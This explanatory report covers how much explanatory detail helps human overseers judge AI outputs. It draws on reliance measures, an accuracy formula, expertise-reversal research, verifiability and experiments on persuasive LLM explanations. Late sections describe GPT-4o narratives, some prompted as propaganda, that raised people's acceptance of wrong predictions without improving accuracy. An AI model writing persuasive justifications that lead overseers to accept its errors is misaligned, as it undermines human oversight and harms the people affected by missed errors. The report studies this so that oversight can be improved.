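# How much explanatory detail helps human overseers judge AI outputs

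## What overseers do with explanations and how their judgement is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when something looks wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and judge its success by whether harm becomes less frequent or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer has to accept, reject or correct each output, which is awkward because the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges who could see an AI system's answers, found that it was hard to give useful help to people who knew the system was usually but not always right.

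Designers usually try to help overseers by attaching an explanation, such as a paragraph of reasons, a list of steps, or sometimes a transcript of two AI systems arguing. Research on teaching gives some reason to doubt that more detail leads to better judgement, since detailed guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful once they know the subject (the expertise reversal effect). Testing that idea on overseers requires defining "detail", "expert" and "better judgement", because each can mean several things.

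### The overseer's task

In a hospital case used by Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool checks head CT scans for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist reviews the result and decides what to do. Suppose the tool also writes a paragraph explaining that there is a bright, crescent-shaped area along the left side of the skull, that its density fits fresh blood, and that it is too large to be a scanning artefact. That paragraph is explanatory detail, meaning anything the overseer sees beyond the output itself. The natural comparison is prediction alone, where the radiologist sees the tool's answer, perhaps with a confidence score, but no reasons.

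The radiologist can use the paragraph to check the left side of the scan for the crescent, or can sign because the paragraph sounds as if a competent colleague wrote it. Both approaches lead to the same decision when the tool is right, so an experimenter can tell them apart only with cases where the tool is wrong.

The paragraph could also repeat itself, add steps such as a density measurement and a comparison with the other side of the brain, or list alternatives such as calcification with a probability for each. Or it could present the same content in a different form, by marking the relevant pixels instead of describing them. Experimenters have tested most of these variations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave some participants the AI's probabilities for every answer option and others a written explanation. Chen,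 Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written reasons with highlighting inside the text under review.

The kinds of detail are hard to vary one at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models as overseers, lengthened an account of the work from four steps to seven and then eight, but the longer versions also had more words and more claims of having checked. The effect followed the claimed checking more than the length. An apparent effect of "longer explanations" on overseers may therefore come from one of the other three kinds of detail.

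An overseer may have expertise in the subject or in the AI. A radiologist who has read head scans for twenty years has expertise in the subject. A developer who knows how often the tool is right when it gives a score of 80%, and on which scanners it fails, has expertise in the AI but may be unable to tell a bleed from a calcified vessel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats the two as separate factors that researchers should measure. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants, which leaves little evidence about experts of either kind.

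Whether someone is a novice or an expert also depends on the task, and a job title is a poor guide. In the study of written reasons and highlighting, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, after all completing the same training module. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the lay people 71.4%, a difference well within chance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks people by their accuracy at the task without AI help, which seems safer where the data allow it.

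### Measures of reliance

An overseer can accept or reject an AI output, and the output can be right or wrong, so each decision has four possible outcomes. Rejecting a right output is called underreliance, and accepting a wrong one is called overreliance. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects. A false alarm is a correct output that the overseer marks as wrong, so the term refers to the overseer's mistake, not the AI's. For example, if a radiology tool reports a bleed that isn't on the scan, and the radiologist rejects the report, the rejection counts as a catch.

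Some researchers use a stricter definition that depends on what the person thought first. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance means switching from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so a person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same error without it. In the tutoring experiment, tutors who saw no AI label were wrong on 52% of the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 66% for those who saw the label and 75% for those who saw the label and written reasons. Much of what the simple definition counts as overreliance would therefore have been error anyway, and only the increase over 52% is attributable to the AI.

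The stricter count can also change which failure looks worse. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. These rates mostly show underreliance. The simple definition still suits oversight well, because a wrong diagnosis that gets through harms the patient whether the AI persuaded the radiologist or the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone.

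Calibration is how closely an overseer's confidence matches their accuracy. An overseer who feels 80% sure about each of a hundred decisions is well calibrated if about eighty of them turn out right. Explanations can change confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve abstract visual puzzles in stages, first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Good calibration doesn't prove that an overseer is checking well, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time, and reports being 90% sure, is perfectly calibrated but catches none of its errors.

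### How accuracy depends on acceptance and catching

Oversight accuracy is the share of cases in which the overseer's final judgement is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, break it into two parts, correct outputs that the overseer accepts and wrong outputs that the overseer overrides. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and *c* the catch rate. Then oversight accuracy is

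A = p·f + (1 − p)·c

This assumes a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If there are more than two options, *c* should count only the wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with the correct answer.

Suppose that added detail changes *f* by Δf and *c* by Δc while *p* stays fixed. The change in accuracy is

ΔA = p·Δf + (1 − p)·Δc

Detail therefore raises accuracy when p·Δf + (1 − p)·Δc is greater than zero. If *f* and *c* both go up, this holds for any AI system. If *f* goes up and *c* goes down, as happens when an explanation simply makes people more willing to agree, accuracy rises only if the gain in *f* is larger than (1 − p)/p times the loss in *c*. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that fraction is one ninth, so a gain of one percentage point in *f* offsets a nine-point loss in *c*.

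Here is an invented example. An AI system is right 90% of the time. With prediction alone, the overseer accepts 90% of its correct outputs and catches 50% of its errors. Adding an explanation moves *f* from 0.90 to 0.95 and *c* from 0.50 to 0.30. Accuracy goes from 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86% to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%. Over 1,000 cases it looks like this:

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
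|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 810 | 855 |
| False alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 30 |
| Errors accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Final judgements right | 860 | 885 |

A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would adopt the explanation, and its overseers would accept 20 more wrong diagnoses in every thousand cases. They would also raise 45 fewer false alarms, so the explanation does net harm if accepting an error is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed bleed could easily be far more than 2.25 times as harmful as an unnecessary second look.

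Whether the explanation helps also depends on how accurate the AI is. If *f* and *c* changed by the same amounts for a system that was right 80% of the time, decision accuracy would stay the same, and for a system that was right 70% of the time it would fall by 2.5 points. In practice, *f* and *c* would probably also vary with the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people overrely on highly accurate automation and underrely on less accurate automation, so a result from an experiment with a 60% accurate AI may not carry over to a 95% accurate one.

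In this example, the system without an overseer would have been right 90% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in either column of the table. An overseer improves accuracy only by making more catches than false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this one would need a catch rate above 45%. Training or paying overseers on accuracy alone would, in a case like this, teach them to approve everything.

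### Discernment and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to see what happened in the example. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, how much evidence of a problem the person wants before rejecting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

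d′ = z(c) − z(1 − f)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, d′ falls from 1.28 to 1.12. The overseer became slightly worse at telling good outputs from bad, and accuracy rose anyway because the overseer rejected less of everything.

Rejecting less is sometimes the right policy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best criterion: multiply the odds that an output is correct by the ratio of what is at stake in judging a correct output to what is at stake in judging a wrong one. For a 90% accurate system with equal stakes, the result is nine, so an overseer should reject only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a correct one. If the stakes are nine times as high for wrong outputs, the criterion drops to one. An explanation that shifts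 an overseer's criterion may move an overly suspicious overseer towards the best one or a careful overseer away from it, and telling which requires knowing the stakes.

The tutoring experiment shows the same pattern in real data, on a smaller scale. The AI was right 80% of the time. When tutors saw written reasons as well as the AI's label, they accepted more of its correct outputs (84.4%, up from 79.4%) but caught fewer of its errors (25%, down from 34%). Their accuracy went from 70.3% to 72.6%, and their time per item rose from about six seconds to ten. Across tutors and lay people together, written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance but had no significant effect on accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed either change. Individual catch rates are rough because each participant saw only four AI errors in each condition.

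Explanations can also improve people's judgement of AI answers. Cohen and colleagues gave students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and found the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. For students who also saw an explanation written by a language model, those figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy was 72.5% instead of 48.5%. Both rates were higher with explanations, so the improvement doesn't depend on a favourable choice of *p*, though each group had only twenty students.

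Studies do not yet routinely report the two rates separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, even though the reviewers had picked studies for their attention to appropriate reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to other work that reports only whether person and AI together do better than the person alone. The overall acceptance rate cannot replace the two rates, because it does not show whether people accept the right outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people accept 66.7% of its outputs. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they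 reject.

### Ratings of trust and helpfulness

Many studies also ask participants how much they trusted the AI or how clear and useful they found the explanation. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) explicitly distinguishes trust, an attitude people report, from reliance, which is what they do. The two can easily differ. A radiologist who distrusts the tool may accept its answer because forty scans are waiting, and one who trusts it may still overrule it on a scan that plainly shows no abnormality.

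Even if overseers reported their trust accurately, they would be rating the tool in general, whereas *f* and *c* depend on how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones in each case. Trust can rise while *f* rises, *c* falls, or both. Helpfulness ratings have the same problem, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer feels helpful to the person it persuades.

Cohen and colleagues measured both ratings and performance. In a visual puzzle experiment with 100 students, those who saw probabilities for every option rated the display significantly clearer than those who saw explanations, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. On the LSAT questions, trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats, while accuracy ranged from 47.0% with probabilities to 72.5% with the language model's explanations. Those explanations also got the highest average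 trust ratings, so preference and performance sometimes agree. But no one could have told from the ratings alone in which experiment the format affected accuracy.

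## Why detailed guidance helps novices and can hinder experts

The students who did better on LSAT questions with written explanations were not trained logicians, and someone who already finds such questions easy might have gained less from them. Educational psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1990s, mostly with apprentices and students. They usually explain it with cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory.

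### Working memory and schemas

In a review of the field, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) explains that working memory can handle only a few new items at once and soon loses them. Long-term memory has no comparable limit. It stores knowledge in organised structures called schemas, which let a person treat many items as one. For example, anyone who knows the answer to 25 × 4 will find 25 × 25 × 4 much easier (Kalyuga, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*).

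In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) asked engineering students for the total resistance of an aquarium pump (20 ohms) and a light (40 ohms) wired in parallel to a 5-volt battery. A beginner without a schema for such problems has to keep these figures in mind while working out which law applies, and may try several wrong combinations first. That search uses up the working memory they need to learn how parallel circuits behave.

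A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out, so the beginner doesn't have to search for the steps. Here, the solution would show that both devices get the full 5 volts, so the pump draws 0.25 amps and the light 0.125. Together they draw 0.375 amps, so the total resistance is 5 divided by 0.375, or about 13.3 ohms. The beginner can then concentrate on why each step follows. In Kalyuga's account, the written steps substitute for the missing schema by guiding what the reader attends to and does next. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves, which is called the worked-example effect.

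An electrician may already know a shortcut, multiplying the two resistances and dividing by their sum (800/60, again 13.3). An electrician who reads the three steps has to work out how they relate to the shortcut, which takes effort and teaches the electrician nothing. Cognitive load theorists call this extraneous load, in contrast to the intrinsic load that comes from the difficulty of the subject. People often learn better when a teacher leaves out information they don't need (the redundancy effect). What is redundant depends on what the reader already knows, so the same three steps can help a beginner and hinder an electrician.

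The theory predicts the most harm when readers can't skip the redundant part. Experts usually still do better than novices with either kind of instruction, but the kind that works better differs between the two groups.

### Experiments that turned novices into experts

Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed the early experiments in 2003. In several of these experiments, researchers followed the same people as they learned. They compared two kinds of instruction on trainees who knew little about a narrow technical topic, gave everyone identical intensive training, and then repeated the comparison.

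*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998) reports experiments in which trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams, either with explanatory text placed inside the diagram or with no text. Beginners learned far more with the text. After training, the group with the diagram alone scored higher and rated the material as easier to follow.

Other experiments compared worked examples with problem solving. Among 24 trainees learning to write programs for relay circuits, worked examples were clearly more effective at first, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the end of training. In a second experiment, trainees who already knew something about the topic learned a different task, writing switching equations. The methods did not differ reliably at first, but by the end the trainees learned more from solving problems. Neither experiment alone shows worked examples starting out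 better than problem solving and ending up worse.

The table gives the effect sizes that Kalyuga reports. Each is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how far scores spread around the average). A positive number means the group given more detailed instruction scored higher on average.

| Comparison | Before training | After training |
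|---|---|---|
| Diagram with text v. diagram alone, operation and troubleshooting test | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Diagram with text v. diagram alone, fault-finding test | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with narration v. diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples v. problem solving, relay programs | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples v. problem solving, switching equations | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples v. exploration, switching equations | 0.69 | −0.33 |

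These large effects come from small experiments, with 17 to 38 people at each stage. Reisslein and colleagues tested 185 students and found a smaller effect. They split the students by a pretest and varied whether a worked example came before or after a practice problem. Seeing the example first helped the low scorers (0.33) and hurt the high scorers (−0.37). Across all the students the order made no difference, so without the pretest the researchers would have missed both effects.

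Two other experiments in Kalyuga's review suggest that guidance helps most when readers know enough to follow it but would struggle without it. Lee and colleagues added icons, such as burners to represent temperature, to a simulation of how gases behave. When pupils had to think about two variables at a time, the icons helped those with little prior knowledge and hindered those with more. With three variables, the icons helped both groups, presumably because the task was now hard for everyone. Seufert gave students help in connecting a scientific text to its pictures, but those with the least knowledge couldn't use it because they lacked the basic concepts.

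### The 2025 meta-analysis

A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support (d = 0.505), and those with more did better with low support (d = −0.428).

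Here *d* is the same kind of effect size as in the table. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, high support would raise a novice's score by about five points and lower a more knowledgeable learner's by about four. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen novice with high support would outscore a randomly chosen novice with low support about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean that support made no difference. For more knowledgeable learners, the figure would be about 38%. The reversal therefore holds on average, but many individuals go against it.

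Learning and the Brain adds that the effect was strongest in higher education, with few studies of primary schools, and weaker in languages and the humanities. Overseers are adults, so the age pattern suggests the effect could apply to them. The subject pattern suggests it may be weaker for tasks such as judging an AI system's summary of a novel. Prior knowledge is also a continuum, and designers can't use an average across studies to determine how much a particular person must know before extra detail stops helping.

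### Load, motivation or effort

Motivation, as well as cognitive load, may explain the reversal. Learning and the Brain describes an explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, independent and connected to others. Support that makes a beginner feel competent can make a knowledgeable learner feel controlled. Kalyuga describes a study in which writing prompts at first helped psychology students who kept learning journals. By the second half of the semester, the prompts made no difference to learning, and students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than those who didn't.

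*The expertise reversal effect* (2011) tested the two explanations against each other. It randomly assigned 104 students with no experience of the topic to be "novices" or "experts" and gave each group different introductory instruction. The students then spent about 30 minutes on animations about gradient descent, a mathematical method for finding the best solution, with or without extra explanatory text. The text helped the novices and hurt the experts. Differences in load explained this result better than differences in overall motivation, but a measure of load partly overlapped with a measure of how much the students expected to succeed.

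That overlap points to a general weakness in the evidence. Researchers mostly measure load by asking people how difficult the material was or how much mental effort it took. Someone bored or annoyed by a long explanation could easily give the same rating as someone whose working memory is full. The claim that load causes the reversal in test scores depends on these ratings, although the evidence for the reversal itself does not.

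McNamara and colleagues suggested a third explanation in 1996. They added explanations to a science text to make it more coherent. Readers who knew little about the subject benefited, but more knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser version on questions that required inference. The researchers argued that knowledgeable readers learn by filling in gaps, so they have less to do when a text has none. On questions about what the text said, both groups did better with the fuller version.

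### From learning to oversight

Students take the test later, without the guidance, whereas an overseer has the explanation on the screen while deciding and may never need to remember it. Some of the harm that detailed guidance does to advanced students probably comes from lost practice, which matters little to a radiologist deciding about one scan. Even within education, the effect can depend on what the test measures. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), an experiment with 93 students learning statistics, the reversal appeared when they had to apply the material to new problems but not when they had to recall it.

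The "experts" in these studies are also far less experienced than a radiologist with twenty years of practice. Kalyuga uses the word for anyone fluent in a narrow class of tasks, and says that even preschool children could be experts at folding paper. The high scorers in the circuit experiment came from the same introductory courses as the low scorers, and the pretest that separated them included the question "What is electrical current?" Whether the effect grows, shrinks or levels off with decades of practice is mostly a guess.

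One experiment did use people with deep knowledge. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler gave readers extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either alone or with a modern English translation and notes after each line. Novices understood the extracts better with the notes. Shakespeare experts did better without them, and the experts who had the notes reported a higher cognitive load. Kalyuga argues that the experts couldn't stop themselves from checking the notes against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play.

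Checking explanations is part of an overseer's job. Cognitive load theory counts this checking as wasted effort because a teacher's notes are supposed to be right, so an expert gains nothing by confirming them. But an AI system's explanation may be wrong. If a radiologist can't read an AI tool's account of a bleed without comparing it with the scan, the comparison may slow them down, but it is also how they would notice that the account is false. So the finding that experts spend effort checking guidance, which seems to be the strongest evidence against giving them explanations, could turn out to be a reason to provide them.

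In the formula for oversight accuracy, *p* is 1 when guidance is always correct, so the catch rate drops out and accuracy depends only on how well people use correct guidance. Education research has mostly studied this case and offers much less evidence about how well people catch errors.

The theory gives some reason to worry about novices' catch rates. Suppose the worked solution for the aquarium adds the parallel resistances together to get 60 ohms. An electrician knows that the total must be less than the smaller of the two resistances and rejects the answer with or without the steps. A beginner who is using the steps in place of a schema has nothing to compare them with. But if the solution uses the right method and then adds 0.25 and 0.125 to get 0.475, the beginner could catch the slip, though only because the steps are shown. Detail should therefore help novices catch errors they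 already know how to check for, but do little to help them catch errors in the knowledge they rely on the AI to supply.

Research on learning from wrong examples applies only partly to oversight. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found that people learned more from wrong examples when they got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. An overseer usually gets neither, because nobody has yet found the error.

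### Checklists as a test of verification

Experiments on checklists for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) come closer, because they test whether guidance helps doctors verify a diagnosis. In *Checklists improve experts’ diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer had 15 experts interpret 18 ECGs under four conditions. They suspected that a checklist would interfere with an expert's first reading, so they proposed using it afterwards to check the diagnosis. Used that way, checklists reduced errors. The experts took longer, but the mental load they reported didn't rise significantly (3.7 with a checklist and 3.3 without). Fifteen people is too few to rule out a modest increase.

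Checklists seem to help novices more than experts, but the evidence is mixed. In *Finding and fixing mistakes*, Sibbald and colleagues studied 44 clinicians at three levels of expertise and found that novices benefited disproportionately. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) then found no overall reduction in errors and no significant difference in benefit between levels of expertise. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* reports that a brief checklist didn't significantly help primary care paediatricians spot dangerous abnormalities in children's ECGs, and suggests that a checklist can't make up for a lack of subject knowledge. That would fit Seufert's students, who knew too little to use the help they got.

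These results weaken the idea that extra guidance generally hinders experts who are checking something, but they don't show that AI explanations are harmless. A doctor using a checklist is directed where to look but still has to judge what is there. An AI explanation usually includes that judgment, so it can mislead in a way that a checklist can't.

### What the theory predicts for overseers

Compared with the AI's prediction alone, a detailed explanation should improve oversight accuracy most for people who know enough to follow it but can't do the task reliably without AI. It should help less for people who are most accurate without AI, and should make them less accurate when it repeats what they know and they can't skip it. There are early hints of this in studies of AI. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that the most detailed explanations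 raised mental demand, and *Precision Proactivity* (2025) found that using AI content was more strongly linked to work quality among less experienced professionals.

For novices, the improvement should come mainly from accepting more correct outputs, so a rise in their accuracy could hide a lower catch rate.

If experts gained at least as much from detail as novices did, on a task where both had room to improve, that would count against the prediction. Room to improve matters because an expert who is right 95% of the time without help can gain at most five percentage points. That limit could explain a small gain for experts, but not a fall in their accuracy.

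A fall in experts' accuracy when they get more detail could come from cognitive load or from persuasion. If detail overloads experts, they should take longer or report more effort, and they should get worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, measured as a lower d′. If they instead accept more outputs of every kind, including wrong ones, while d′ stays about the same, the explanation has shifted their criterion for accepting outputs, and persuasion is the likelier cause.

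## When an explanation aids checking and when it only persuades

An explanation can also raise acceptance for a good reason, by letting the overseer confirm that the output is right. The radiologist who looks for the bright crescent and finds it has reason to be somewhat more confident in the output.

Averaged over many experiments, explanations add little to an AI's advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles in which people chose among set answers (XAI stands for explainable AI). People who saw explained advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who saw the advice alone (7,706 participants in the latter comparison). Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference,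 whether it listed the features that mattered, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. The small average could mean that explanations never do much, or that some help while others do harm.

### The cost of checking

By the early 2020s, most experimenters had found that people given explanations accepted wrong AI answers at least as often as people shown only the AI's prediction. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that these people were making a strategic choice. An overseer can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Each option takes some time and effort and has some chance of giving the right answer, and people choose the one that seems to offer the best balance. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much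 work as the task itself. If an AI estimates the calories in a photo of a meal and lists its guess for each ingredient, checking those guesses is roughly as hard as estimating the total.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their model in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. Let *B* be what the overseer gains from a right final answer, *p* the AI's accuracy, *q* the overseer's chance of being right after checking, and *C* the verification cost. Checking is worthwhile when

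(q − p)·B > C

An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering *C* or raising *q*. The formula also suggests why people check accurate systems so little. If checking always reveals the truth, it adds 20 percentage points of accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only two points when the AI is right 98% of the time. The overseer of the more accurate system should therefore accept a *C* only a tenth as large. *B* is the overseer's own gain, which may be smaller than the gain to the person affected. A missed bleed harms the patient far more than it harms the radiologist, so a radiologist with forty scans waiting may check less than the patient would want.

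To test the model, the researchers asked people which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes. It reduced overreliance on 50 by 50 mazes, where accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis.

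The model predicts no difference for the smallest mazes, which people can solve about as easily as they can check a route. But the researchers expected the route to help on the medium mazes as well, and it didn't. The model seems to be right that explanations help more on harder tasks, but it doesn't predict how hard a task must be before they help.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the route in words ("left, left, up, right") had to trace it square by square, and they accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it highlighted. An exploratory comparison found no difference between the group given words and the group given only the prediction. Raising the bonus for each right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the model predicts for a larger *B*.

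In a follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. A real system that could detect the crossing would presumably correct its answer instead of marking the error. Even the ordinary highlighted routes were unusually helpful, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model's explanation may leave out the step that contains the error.

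### Answers that a reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. One such problem is whether every point in a network can be coloured using only three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, highlighting a route through a large maze makes the solution easy to check.

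When people can easily check an AI's answers, even an inaccurate AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time without it. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and sort the remaining pictures themselves, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

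Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is different. A tool might list the defendant's age and number of previous arrests as the basis for its prediction. A judge can confirm both facts and still not know what the defendant will do. Similarly, two people could submit identical loan applications and get identical predictions and explanations, yet one could repay and the other default. More explanatory detail wouldn't help the lender tell them apart, because the outcome depends on things that aren't in the application.

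Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where they judged that it did, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already available. Outperforming both is also a demanding standard for oversight, since an explanation could help an overseer catch many more errors and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

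An explanation may also let an overseer check an answer only partly, by exposing a wrong answer without showing the right one. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the overseer knows the route is invalid but not which exit is right, and still has to solve the maze. A list of important features can occasionally expose an error, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. More often, an AI gives a credible reason for a wrong answer or a poor reason for a right one, so the overseer learns little about the answer by judging the reason.

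On this view, an explanation needn't be faithful, meaning it needn't describe how the AI actually reached its answer. A valid route to an exit proves that the exit works, however the AI found the route. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures and give people unjustified confidence. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different tasks. Faithfulness matters more when an overseer can't verify the answer and has to judge it by the AI's reasons.

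### Reasons that raise acceptance without better judgement

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on the kind of task that Fok and Weld consider hard to verify. Of the 320 people they recruited online, half judged whether a secondary school student had passed a course, and half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67–76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt.

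A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a narrative in one of three styles. For the neutral version, the researchers asked the model only to explain its prediction. For the mildly persuasive version they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the extreme version they asked for propaganda and logical fallacies. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

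One case was a married 28-year-old manager with a degree and large investment gains who worked 28 hours a week. All three narratives predicted a high income and explained the short hours in a way that fit the prediction. The neutral one explained that executives often get bonuses and stock options. The extreme one described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and called the short hours a strategic choice. A model could just as easily have written that 28 hours a week is too few for such a salary. The narratives mostly repeated facts from the table and added a favourable interpretation to each, so readers had very little to check.

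Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), but reliance, the share of decisions in which people followed the AI, did (p = 0.03). Reliance was significantly higher with neutral narratives than with prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive narratives fell just short of significance, and reliance seemed to taper with extreme ones, perhaps because the propaganda put people off. These results only partly support the researchers' prediction that more persuasive narratives would raise reliance and lower accuracy.

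An exploratory analysis split the decisions by whether the AI was right. In every condition, people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but much of the rise in reliance was on incorrect ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed flat. By the formula for oversight accuracy, when an AI is right about 70% of the time, each percentage point gained in accepting correct outputs offsets a loss of about 2.3 points in the catch rate. Because the exploratory analysis was unplanned, it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

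The three kinds of narrative had similar average word counts, so comparing them shows the effect of style more than length. Comparing the narratives with the prediction alone can't separate style from length. GPT-4o is also an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found a similar pattern of differences in persuasive language between the styles, but they didn't test the newer narratives on people.

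Factual questions can produce the same problem, even though a reader could look up the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so checking for contradictions would not have helped with the other nine.

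### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues compared forms of AI support in two experiments and got opposite results. In one, students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Seeing the AI's answer therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, and there was no evidence that a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities added to it. The AI was right 60% of the time, so students with AI support did about as well as they would have by copying its answers.

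The written explanations may have made errors harder to catch. Students who saw them corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. However, the differences in correction rates across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Each group had only 20 students, and the groups saw different selections of puzzles with predictions from different models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

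The probabilities contained useful information that students weren't fully using. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule for making the final choice would have scored 69.5%, compared with the same students' 60.5%. The rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next, and kept the student's answer otherwise.

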